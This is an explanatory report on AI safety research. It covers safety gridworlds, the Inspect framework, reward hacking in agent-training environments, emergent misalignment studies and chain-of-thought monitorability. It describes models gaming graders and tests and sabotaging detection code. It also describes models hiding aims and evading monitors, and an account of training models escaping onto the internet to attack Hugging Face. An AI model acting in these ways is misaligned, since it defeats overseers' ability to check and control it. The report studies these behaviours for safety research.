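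In another environment, one square has a 50% chance of freezing the agent, and the agent can press a button elsewhere to prevent this. The researchers want the agent to accept the interruption rather than press the button, as a stand-in for letting people switch it off.

Two years later, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a more elaborate set. It had 18 environments, plus nine more for finding faults in an agent's basic performance, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. In each, a simulated robot must complete a task, such as reaching a goal, while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym counts collisions and other accidents separately from the reward, so researchers can compare how many mistakes different algorithms make while they learn. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compared the aim to training a self-driving car to avoid accidents without it ever having one.

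Academic researchers used both sets in work on safe reinforcement learning, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) included them among the field's popular benchmarks. But leading companies didn't adopt them to train their models, and Safety Gym's code is now marked as an archive.

The difference from RLHF is better explained by how the researchers expected AI training to change than by who they were, since some of the same people worked on both. Leike went on to co-lead the team that built InstructGPT, and Dario Amodei co-authored both the preferences paper and the Safety Gym paper. Ray, Achiam and Amodei predicted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that developers would increasingly train agents directly in the real world, because simulations couldn't capture complications such as dealing with people. An agent that learned there by trial and error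 could hurt someone.

Frontier developers instead pre-trained models on text and then had them practise in software, such as the copy of Airbnb that Barber and Denain described. Mistakes there don't affect real bookings, so developers could tolerate a great many errors during training and mostly didn't need a tool for avoiding them.

Learning to push boxes around a grid safely also didn't make a model noticeably more useful to customers, whereas companies buy today's agent environments because practice in them makes models better at paid work. The hidden score was hard to reuse too. A gridworld's designers know exactly which outcomes are bad and can count them, but if a model is asked to tidy up a company's database, somebody first has to work out what counts as damage. Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike, later cited the gridworlds as an example of the small, artificial settings that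 alignment research needed to move beyond.

If DeepMind and OpenAI had never released these environments, frontier training would probably look much the same today. Academic researchers would have lacked some convenient shared tests, although they might have built others. The gridworlds have at least outlasted the kind of agent they were made for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave them to language models as text, without explaining the goal or what counted as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* used five of them and added realistic counterparts, including a database migration and a compliance review. Researchers can still use the distinction between the visible reward and the real aim, even though the robots and grids no longer resemble frontier AI.

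### A shared tool for testing models

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A researcher supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a way to score its work. Inspect runs the test on whichever model the researcher chooses and keeps detailed records. By June 2026 a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offered more than 200 ready-made tests.

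Several organisations gave up their own software to use Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new evaluations in Inspect. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, is also switching, and recommends Inspect for new projects on the page for its old tool, *Vivaria*. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model (CAISI, 2026).

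At least one frontier developer also uses Inspect in its release process. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* states that Petri is built on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops Inspect with AISI, so that outsiders would see the tool's results as neutral.

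Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo made Inspect its default framework for tests. Moving old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs, and Apollo would lose control over design decisions. But converting tests whenever a partner used different software had been painful, and a common framework would make that unnecessary. Apollo called Inspect a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. As in Arthur's model, each new user makes the framework more valuable to the next. Apollo was also impressed by Inspect's developers, who sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

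Without Inspect, these organisations would still have tested models, as Apollo and METR were already doing. They would probably have duplicated more work and found it harder to share tests, or they might have settled on another framework. AISI had good timing, because demand for evaluations was growing and existing users could still switch without too much work. It also gave the software away and had no commercial model of its own to promote.

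A successful default still needs upkeep. *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, reports that in late 2025 the group was short of money to maintain the test collection. Arcadia had asked for enough to pay the equivalent of three full-time staff, but its AISI contract covered only 1.2, so it sought another $50,000 from donors for the next few months. Users complained that some tests crashed and others failed unnoticed, for instance because a model had hacked the reward.

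Such faults matter more when many people rely on the same code. The US centre, for example, based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals, so an undetected error there could mislead evaluators in two countries. One repair to shared code can also help everyone who uses it, if somebody has the time to make it.

Inspect changed how evaluators run tests, which is quite different from changing how developers build models. It doesn't set a passing score, and no developer has to delay a release because of a result. It may have spread so easily partly because companies that adopt it commit to very little.

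### Ethicists in the laboratory

The toolkit and the training method influenced developers by giving them something to use. A researcher who joins a laboratory hopes to influence decisions directly. Most formal studies of this approach come from other sciences. In the 2000s Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, spent an extended period with engineers in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He called his approach midstream modulation because it acts on research already under way, after funders have approved it but before regulators see a product.

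Fisher met regularly with engineering researchers and asked about their current work using a simple set of questions: what decision they faced, what they were taking into account, what alternatives they had, and what might result from each. In *Ethnographic Invention* (2007), he reported that these conversations, besides recording how the researchers made decisions, led them to consider things they would otherwise have overlooked, and that this affected some of their practical choices.

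The approach grew into a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which from 2009 placed doctoral students from the humanities and social sciences in about 20 laboratories in several countries, typically for 12 weeks. Daan Schuurbiers carried out two such studies, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and Arizona State University. In *What Happens in the Lab* (2011), he distinguished two kinds of learning. Scientists may find better ways to pursue their existing aims, such as working more safely, or they may begin to question the aims and assumptions themselves. He found signs of both, but thought that work in laboratories should go together with changes in institutions and policy.

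These studies are better evidence that such conversations can work than of how much they usually achieve. Each involved few researchers, and the laboratories that received a visitor weren't chosen at random. Interviews before and after a stay can show that someone's thinking changed, but it might have changed anyway during a project. The visitor who asked the questions usually also judged whether the questions had made a difference, and participants who liked the visitor had a reason to say they had.

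The changes were also local. When one group handles its materials more carefully, the rest of its field doesn't necessarily follow, and a 12-week study can't show whether the habit lasts after the visitor leaves. Most of the hosts were university laboratories that had agreed to take part, where a new procedure was unlikely to delay a product launch or give a competitor an advantage.

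## What can safety researchers settle early in agent-training environments?

Training environments can reach many AI developers more easily than one laboratory's careful practices can, because a start-up can sell the same environment to several developers, who then train their models on the grader that comes with it. Suppliers and developers haven't yet settled how to build these graders, check them or report their faults. Experiments since late 2025 have shown that a bad grader can damage a model, although researchers disagree about how far the damage spreads.

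### The parts of an environment

The bug-fixing agent described earlier is given a written description of a bug. It usually has a file editor and a command line, which it uses inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that the developer can reset after every attempt. The agent isn't supposed to see the tests, and the grader turns their results into a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the latest models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how the company builds such tasks in bulk. Xiaomi collects fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the complaints that led to them. If a complaint is too vague, a language model uses the fix to write a fuller one, without details that would reveal the solution. Some tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, while others must pass both times to check that the fix broke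 nothing else. Xiaomi repeats these checks eight times and requires the same result each time.

A grader can still accept false solutions if its tests check too little, or reject correct ones if its tests require something the task never mentioned. The second mistake is common even in carefully made problem sets. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a July 2026 essay on why reward hacking persists, cites two audits. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official answers to FrontierMath, whose problems expert mathematicians had reviewed. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, checked for something the description had left out. Neither set was meant for training, but an agent trained on tasks like these could often earn the reward only by getting around the grader.

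### How a weak grader rewards cheating

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts customer records, and the grader tests it on three short lists. An honest solution sorts any list, while a false one checks for those three lists and returns stored answers. Both earn a reward of 1, so training strengthens both.

In a simplified version of training, the model makes many attempts each round, and the developer trains it to imitate the ones that passed. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, because the task is hard, while false solutions always pass. If 1% of attempts are false at the start, false solutions make up 4.8% of the passes, and so 4.8% of the attempts in the next round. The ratio of false to honest attempts grows fivefold every round, and after four rounds 86% of attempts are false. If the task were easier and honest attempts passed 80% of the time, only 2.4% of attempts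 would be false after four rounds.

An imperfect grader can prevent this, because false solutions spread only if they pass more often than honest attempts. When honest attempts pass 20% of the time, a grader that catches more than 80% of false solutions will make cheating rarer with each round. When honest attempts pass 2% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 98%. Developers choose hard tasks because a model learns most from problems it usually fails but sometimes solves, so the most useful training tasks need the strictest graders.

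Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they can have the same weakness. Xiaomi's models make 16 attempts at each task, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all 16 fail, none is above average, and Xiaomi discards the group. If 15 honest attempts fail and one false solution passes, training on that task strengthens only the false solution.

Task difficulty matters after training too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tests tool-using agents, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions of them.

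### Does cheating lead to worse behaviour?

Flawed graders are a safety concern, as well as a quality-control problem, if they can cause harm beyond bad code. The strongest evidence that they can comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on made-up documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and that allowed those forms of cheating.

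When the model learned to cheat on coding tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The model cooperated with malicious users and disrupted monitoring. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in chats but not in more complex agent tasks.

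Three remedies worked in those experiments: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but because it is now following instructions, training is less likely to teach it that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Inoculation prompting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%.

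Outsiders couldn't check the result directly, because Anthropic's environments and model weights are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used programming-contest problems with three known flaws in the grading. In one version, they described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, but most of the models learned to do so anyway.

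Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent than in Anthropic's results. The institute averaged six tests into one score. Among the cheating models it highlighted, that score ranged from about 4% to 6% when the prompt described the flaws, and from about 6% to 13% when the models had learned about them from documents. Much of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. Some of the increase may not have come from cheating, because training on the documents raised two models' scores before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen that effect.

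In July 2026, a third group let its two models discover the exploits during training, without ever telling them about the flaws. Both came to cheat often, and they also cheated more in some environments outside their training. But they showed essentially no wider misbehaviour on the six kinds of test that Anthropic had used.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | July 2026 experiment |
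|---|---|---|---|
| Models | An Anthropic model | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| Environments | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Programming-contest problems | A varied set, mostly software engineering |
| How the models learned of the flaws | Prompts or made-up documents | Prompts or made-up documents | By trial and error |
| Ways to cheat | A few that always worked | Three that always worked | Many, some specific to one task |
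| Wider misbehaviour | Strong on every kind of test | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Several differences could explain these results. The choice of model isn't enough by itself, because both July models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead. Reading about cheating beforehand may teach a model to connect it with malice, though Anthropic also saw misalignment when it used only prompts. The number of exploits may also matter, since a model that learns one trick that always works might come to treat cheating as part of its character, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might just learn the tricks. The July training may also have been too short or too weak. Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Doing so would require training one model several times and changing one feature at a time.

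Models also differ in how easily they learn to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a library of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw. The group fine-tuned models on half of the kinds and tested them on the rest without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new flaws and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. In reinforcement learning, Qwen models hardly learned to cheat unless prompted to look for exploits. Other researchers have reportedly failed to produce emergent misalignment in this way and published nothing, so the published results probably make it look more common than it is.

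But a model can do damage without having a malicious character. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Persistence in pursuit of a score would be enough to explain this. So the July experiment is reassuring about sabotage and hidden aims, but much less so about what a capable model that cheats will do to get its reward.

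### How cheating spreads between models

One flawed environment can affect models that never trained in it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with four deliberately flawed environments. In one, the model learned to behave safely only when a request looked like a test. In another, it graded its own answers and learned to claim they were correct. A third rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the fourth let the model change its own score.

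Skill at one exploit carried over to others only in limited ways. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* calls the exploits general skills, which is a stronger claim than the paper's own summary makes. Student models copied their teacher's exploits, but in several cases an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it.

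*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating a model had learned by copying before reinforcement learning increased drastically once that training began, and then appeared in unfamiliar kinds of task. Many developers train new models on an older model's successful attempts, so a new model could inherit a flaw from an environment its developer no longer uses.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other while they work, without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even when the cheat they saw had been rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. Developers who share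 records of past attempts among agents may therefore need to remove rejected cheats as well as accepted ones.

### Catching it during training

If a developer can't find every flaw in advance, it can watch for cheating as the model trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, compared ways of doing this in two flawed environments, one for coding and one for medical conversations, where the reward partly favored flattery. In the coding environment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could tamper with the tests that checked its work. Without countermeasures, it learned to do so within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating 79% of the time.

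A developer can use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts, then either penalise them or leave them out of training. Both approaches almost eliminated cheating when the monitor was always right, and penalties worked slightly better. Leaving attempts out removes the reward for cheating but doesn't discourage the habits that tend to come with it.

Real monitors make mistakes. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training. When the researchers deliberately made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, one of three training runs with penalties still ended in cheating. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time, and penalising what it flagged left no cheating. The kind of mistake a monitor makes may matter more than the number of mistakes, although three runs of a small model are too little evidence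 to be sure. Penalties from a poor monitor also made the model worse at coding, because they punished honest work.

Inoculation prompting gave only modest and variable protection here. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic tested whether a cheating model would misbehave elsewhere, while this comparison tested whether the model would stop cheating once permission to cheat was removed. The UK institute's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, since on two of its tests the most misaligned models had received inoculation prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could provide the same benefit. Training models on about 56,000 texts that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour didn't prevent the wider misalignment. For now, a developer would do better to fix the grader than to rely on changing what cheating means to the model.

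### Conventions that are still open

The most basic convention is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. An agent that can't read the hidden tests, change the score or download the published answer has fewer ways to cheat. Thaman found that simple measures like these cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without making agents any less successful at their tasks. Xiaomi removes later versions of the code and leftover files that might contain the answer, and blocks network access. Most engineers would accept these measures in principle, but there is no agreed minimum that a buyer could ask every supplier to meet.

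Auditing before use is less settled. Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts and compared its verdicts with the rewards they had received. A disagreement meant the tests might be too loose or too strict. Another agent then tried to break into the environment and found many ways in that Xiaomi's staff hadn't seen. Each round of repairs exposed more, so the staff repeated the process until the agent could no longer break in. Xiaomi still kept checking during training, because an improving model may find shortcuts that the earlier agent missed.

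Safety researchers could make such audits comparable. For each batch of tasks, a supplier might publish the share of false solutions its grader catches and the share of correct ones it rejects. The buyer could compare the first figure with how often its own model solves the tasks honestly, to see whether cheating would earn more reward than honest attempts. Someone would have to provide the false solutions. As a related tool, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers environments with built-in flaws that a program can monitor, so that researchers can count cheating automatically.

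Most environments also give an agent no good way to report that a task is broken. An agent that gets stuck with nobody to tell can earn a reward only by continuing to try, so it may learn never to stop. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that only some suppliers include a simulated user who accepts a report of failure, and that their standards for a good report probably differ. A model might respond to this inconsistency by ignoring users and continuing the task. The essay has no direct evidence for this because the environments are private, but researchers with access could check it quickly.

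One untested proposal is to reward a model more for reporting a flaw in a task than for passing it, say 1.1 instead of 1. The model would explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which passes. Judges would check the report, and people would confirm it and repair the task. If cheating always succeeded, judges would have to accept more than 91% of genuine reports for reporting to earn more on average, so the scheme would need accurate judges or a larger bonus. It would also train models to look for flaws, a useful skill for an attacker.

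Keeping a record of known flaws poses a similar problem. Software security has had a public catalogue of vulnerabilities since 1999, and a version for graders would save suppliers from repeating each other's mistakes. But published descriptions of flaws can end up in training data. In the UK institute's experiments, both Olmo models learned to cheat without any hint in the prompt after they were trained on documents that described the flaws. The institute released its flawed environments so that others could study them, while the July group kept its full code private because it feared that developers would train on public environments without checking them. A catalogue that suppliers and researchers could search but that stayed out of training data would avoid most of the risk.

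### Who builds and sells environments

Frontier developers build some environments themselves and buy others. Xiaomi uses GitHub, requests from its own employees, public collections and licensed suppliers. The suppliers are attracting investment and starting to merge. Mercor, which supplies training data, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In the same week, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments. Its backers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

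Some suppliers also sell to competitors in different countries. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, American data companies provide environments to Chinese labs. The six largest of those labs reportedly spend about $500 million a year with such companies, but that figure covers data work in general, and nobody has published one for environments alone. One supplier's graders could therefore improve or harm models in both countries, depending on how good the graders are.

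No format appears to have become the common standard. Prime Intellect, a start-up, opened a public hub for environments in August 2025, and Meta and Hugging Face proposed a shared interface called OpenEnv that October. The UK institute ran its experiments in Inspect. Xiaomi has released a set of environments with its training software. These formats mainly determine how an agent connects to a task, and the quality of the grader depends on whoever builds it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking, but buyers can't check an environment against so general a warning.

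Early entry has the best chance of lasting effects in agent-training environments. A shared format could lock in the way Arthur's model predicts. If it had a required field for audit results, or a standard way for an agent to report a broken task, each new supplier would adopt those with the format. Adding them after thousands of environments existed would mean reworking each one. Safety Gym also offered researchers a shared format, but frontier developers had no use for it. They are already buying agent-training environments.

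### Would developers fix bad graders anyway?

Developers have good commercial reasons to prevent reward hacking. A model that learns to fool tests wastes expensive training and gives customers code that only appears to work. Buyers of training environments reportedly treat resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality, and an Anthropic researcher has said that strengthening environments is the company's main defence. If these reports are right, outside safety researchers might spend a year on work that developers would have done anyway.

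The results so far are very uneven. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

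OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also varied widely within Google, where Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These models differ in much more than their training environments, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from better graders. A model that recognises a test may also cheat less than it otherwise would. In a small experiment at the UK institute, telling a misaligned model that it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than asking it to behave well.

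Still, the lowest rates show that a developer can get its models to cheat far less than some competitors' models, perhaps quickly. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same software tasks. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ, so these results don't measure a decline, but they suggest that a determined developer doesn't need outsiders to tell it that cheating is a problem.

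Commercial pressure works best on flaws that a developer can see and that cost it money. A developer would have little reason to investigate exploits like those in the ICML paper, which sometimes didn't lower performance scores. A supplier also has no reason to make its simulated users consistent with a rival's, even if the mixture teaches models to ignore users. And if cheating makes a model more likely to deceive people or attack other companies' computers, some of the harm falls on people who never bought the model. Safety researchers will probably add little by finding another way to fool a coding test, but they could add more by measuring how a flaw affects a model's behavior elsewhere or by getting competing suppliers to agree on an audit.

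### Do better environments make models more capable?

The other objection is that accurate graders also make models better at their work. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, whose score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Its smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Xiaomi used larger batches, more varied environments and more careful grading at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the grading. But the ICLR comparison also supports the objection, since the small model that trained under a perfect monitor solved slightly more problems honestly than one that trained with no flaw to exploit.

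The same is true of RLHF, which became a default because it improved the product. A researcher who wants developers to adopt a safer grader can't easily avoid offering them a better one. If developers would soon have fixed the flaw themselves, the researcher has done little to speed them up, but also little to improve safety.

How much work on training environments adds to capabilities depends on the kind of work. New sets of difficult tasks with excellent graders mainly teach models to do more, and suppliers already have good reason to build them. Auditing existing tasks adds less, because much of what it removes is reward that models earned by cheating. Teaching a model to stop and report a broken task may lower its score on tests that count only finished work. Developers have the least commercial reason to pay for this last kind of work, which makes it the strongest candidate for safety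 funding.

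## How does a new architecture change what overseers can read?

A developer can fix a weak grader between training runs, but has to choose a model's architecture before pre-training, which is slow and expensive to repeat. Converting a finished model is possible, but Raschka reports that training a looped model from scratch gave better results for Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small looped model mentioned earlier. Safety researchers who want an architecture that keeps reasoning readable therefore have to make their case early. The strength of that case depends on how much of a model's readability comes from its architecture.

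### Why an ordinary transformer has to write

Results from a transformer's upper layers can get back to its lower layers only as written tokens, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing. A longer prompt doesn't raise that limit, because attention lets the tenth layer use what the first nine worked out about any earlier token, but nothing the eleventh worked out.

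Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. The model can do 40 steps before it has to produce a token, so a 400-step calculation takes at least ten passes through the layers. Each pass before the last produces a token, so the model writes at least nine tokens of working before the answer. Real layers don't divide up work so neatly, but they have the same kind of limit.

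Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a later model might lose that habit. Necessity is the firmer protection, but it only ensures that the tokens carry information the model uses, and nothing in the architecture makes them readable. People can usually follow them because the model learned its language from human text. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a database, may also take so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write it out.

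To test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, researchers prevent it from doing so and give it tasks of different lengths. Its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon is the length of the longest task it can still complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon has doubled roughly every year.

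### What looping adds

A looped transformer sends results back down without turning them into text. When a group of layers has finished with a token, its output goes in again at the bottom of the same group. If a model has L layers and runs m of them k times, each token passes through

L + (k − 1)m

layers. A 40-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times has a depth of 40 + 2 × 20 = 80. It could do the 400-step calculation in five passes, with four tokens of working instead of nine. It could do a 60-step calculation without writing anything, whereas the ordinary 40-layer model would have to write at least one token. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs all 22 of its layers twice, for a depth of 44. One version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

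These models can still do only a limited amount of reasoning before they have to write. Other designs could remove that limit. If a model fed its internal state into the next step in place of a token, it could reason indefinitely without producing any text for overseers to read. Korbak and colleagues warned that models like this, which reason in a continuous latent space, might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. Some looped designs let the model decide how many passes each token gets, usually up to a fixed maximum.

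Depth removes the need to write, and looping is only one way to add depth. An ordinary transformer with 44 different layers is as deep as Nanbeige4.2-3B and does about the same amount of computation per token. Raschka explains that looping roughly halves the memory needed for the layers' weights but doesn't reduce computation or the memory that attention uses for earlier tokens. A developer who agreed not to loop could therefore build a deeper ordinary model, which would need more memory for its weights.

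Outsiders can't tell which of these OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this fits either a looped model or one with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

### How to score readability

Depth limits how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but overseers also need to know how much they can learn from what it does write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, spanning 24 environments, to measure this. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader with access to the correct answer then checks the monitor's answer.

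The evaluations come in three kinds. In an intervention test, the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint to the prompt, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In a process test, they give the model a task with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

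The score, called g-mean², is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. Suppose an agent does 100 coding tasks and cheats on 40. If the monitor flags 32 of the 40 cheats and clears 54 of the 60 honest attempts, its rates are 80% and 90%, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0 because it would clear no honest attempts. One that flagged half the attempts at random would score 0.25. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 60% of the time.

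Intervention tests need to correct for how often the model would give the hinted answer anyway. If a model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 60% with it, the hint accounts for only 40 of those 60 percentage points. In about a third of the runs that end in the hinted answer, the hint had no influence for the monitor to detect.

Chance can also make an effect appear where none exists. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test of deliberate underperformance in which monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. The model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, and the score had come to depend on wrong answers that looked deliberate by chance. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an intervention had any effect and the rest to calculate the score. They report nothing if fewer than 10%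 of the problems pass this check.

A low score can mean that the relevant information is missing from the text or that the monitor can't interpret it. But a chain of thought doesn't have to include everything. As Guan and colleagues point out, a model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can fill that in.

In April 2026 OpenAI released the code for the score and most of the test data, leaving out tests that used private or restricted data. It hoped other developers would begin to publish their own results. But it said it wouldn't support the accompanying program for running the tests, which was only an illustration, so another developer would have more work to do before adopting the tests. Inspect, by contrast, spread partly because its developers kept improving it.

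The 2025 results were fairly encouraging. Monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and outputs, and longer chains were easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

### Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and three newer tests. The comparison was less encouraging when no attempt was made to get the models to evade monitoring. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed for longer chains. A monitor that read only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra. A monitor that read all three, as OpenAI's production monitors do, again scored lower on Astra at most lengths.

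Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests. That comparison makes Astra look easier to oversee than it is in practice, because users choose an effort setting, not a length, and at the same setting Astra gives overseers less to read.

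In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In the first, which used health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. However, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. In the second, which used impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter reasoning chains tended to present a workaround for cheating the test as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI didn't think Astra was necessarily doing this deliberately.

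The size of the gap may depend partly on the monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge both models, and reasoning in Sol's own style may be easier for it to follow. The choice of monitor couldn't explain the empty chains, which contain nothing for any monitor to read.

Astra also did much better than earlier models when OpenAI stopped it from writing any reasoning, including on tasks where it had to give a number immediately. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that its no-CoT time horizon might be about ten times as long. If the horizon normally doubles every year, a tenfold rise would take more than three years. OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting with reasoning switched off, but a model that can do more without written reasoning needs to write less of it on any setting.

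OpenAI investigated a related change, a rise in CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to hide its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at it and got worse with more post-training. Astra was much better at it than Sol, and improved during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading, and quite confident that architecture hadn't caused the rise. It also found that controllability had risen along with the ability to work without writing out reasoning, but its statement about architecture covered only controllability.

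### One model at several depths

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a small model, released in November, that runs its middle layers three times per token. The start-up also released a research model that can run with different numbers of passes. This allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can compare the same weights at different depths.

Looping may make a model only modestly deeper. Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion weights for each token, or 5.4 billion if a weight is counted each time it is used. The two extra passes through the looped layers add 2 billion, so those layers hold about 1 billion of the 3.4 billion weights. If the weights are spread evenly across layers, three passes make the model roughly 60% deeper than one pass would.

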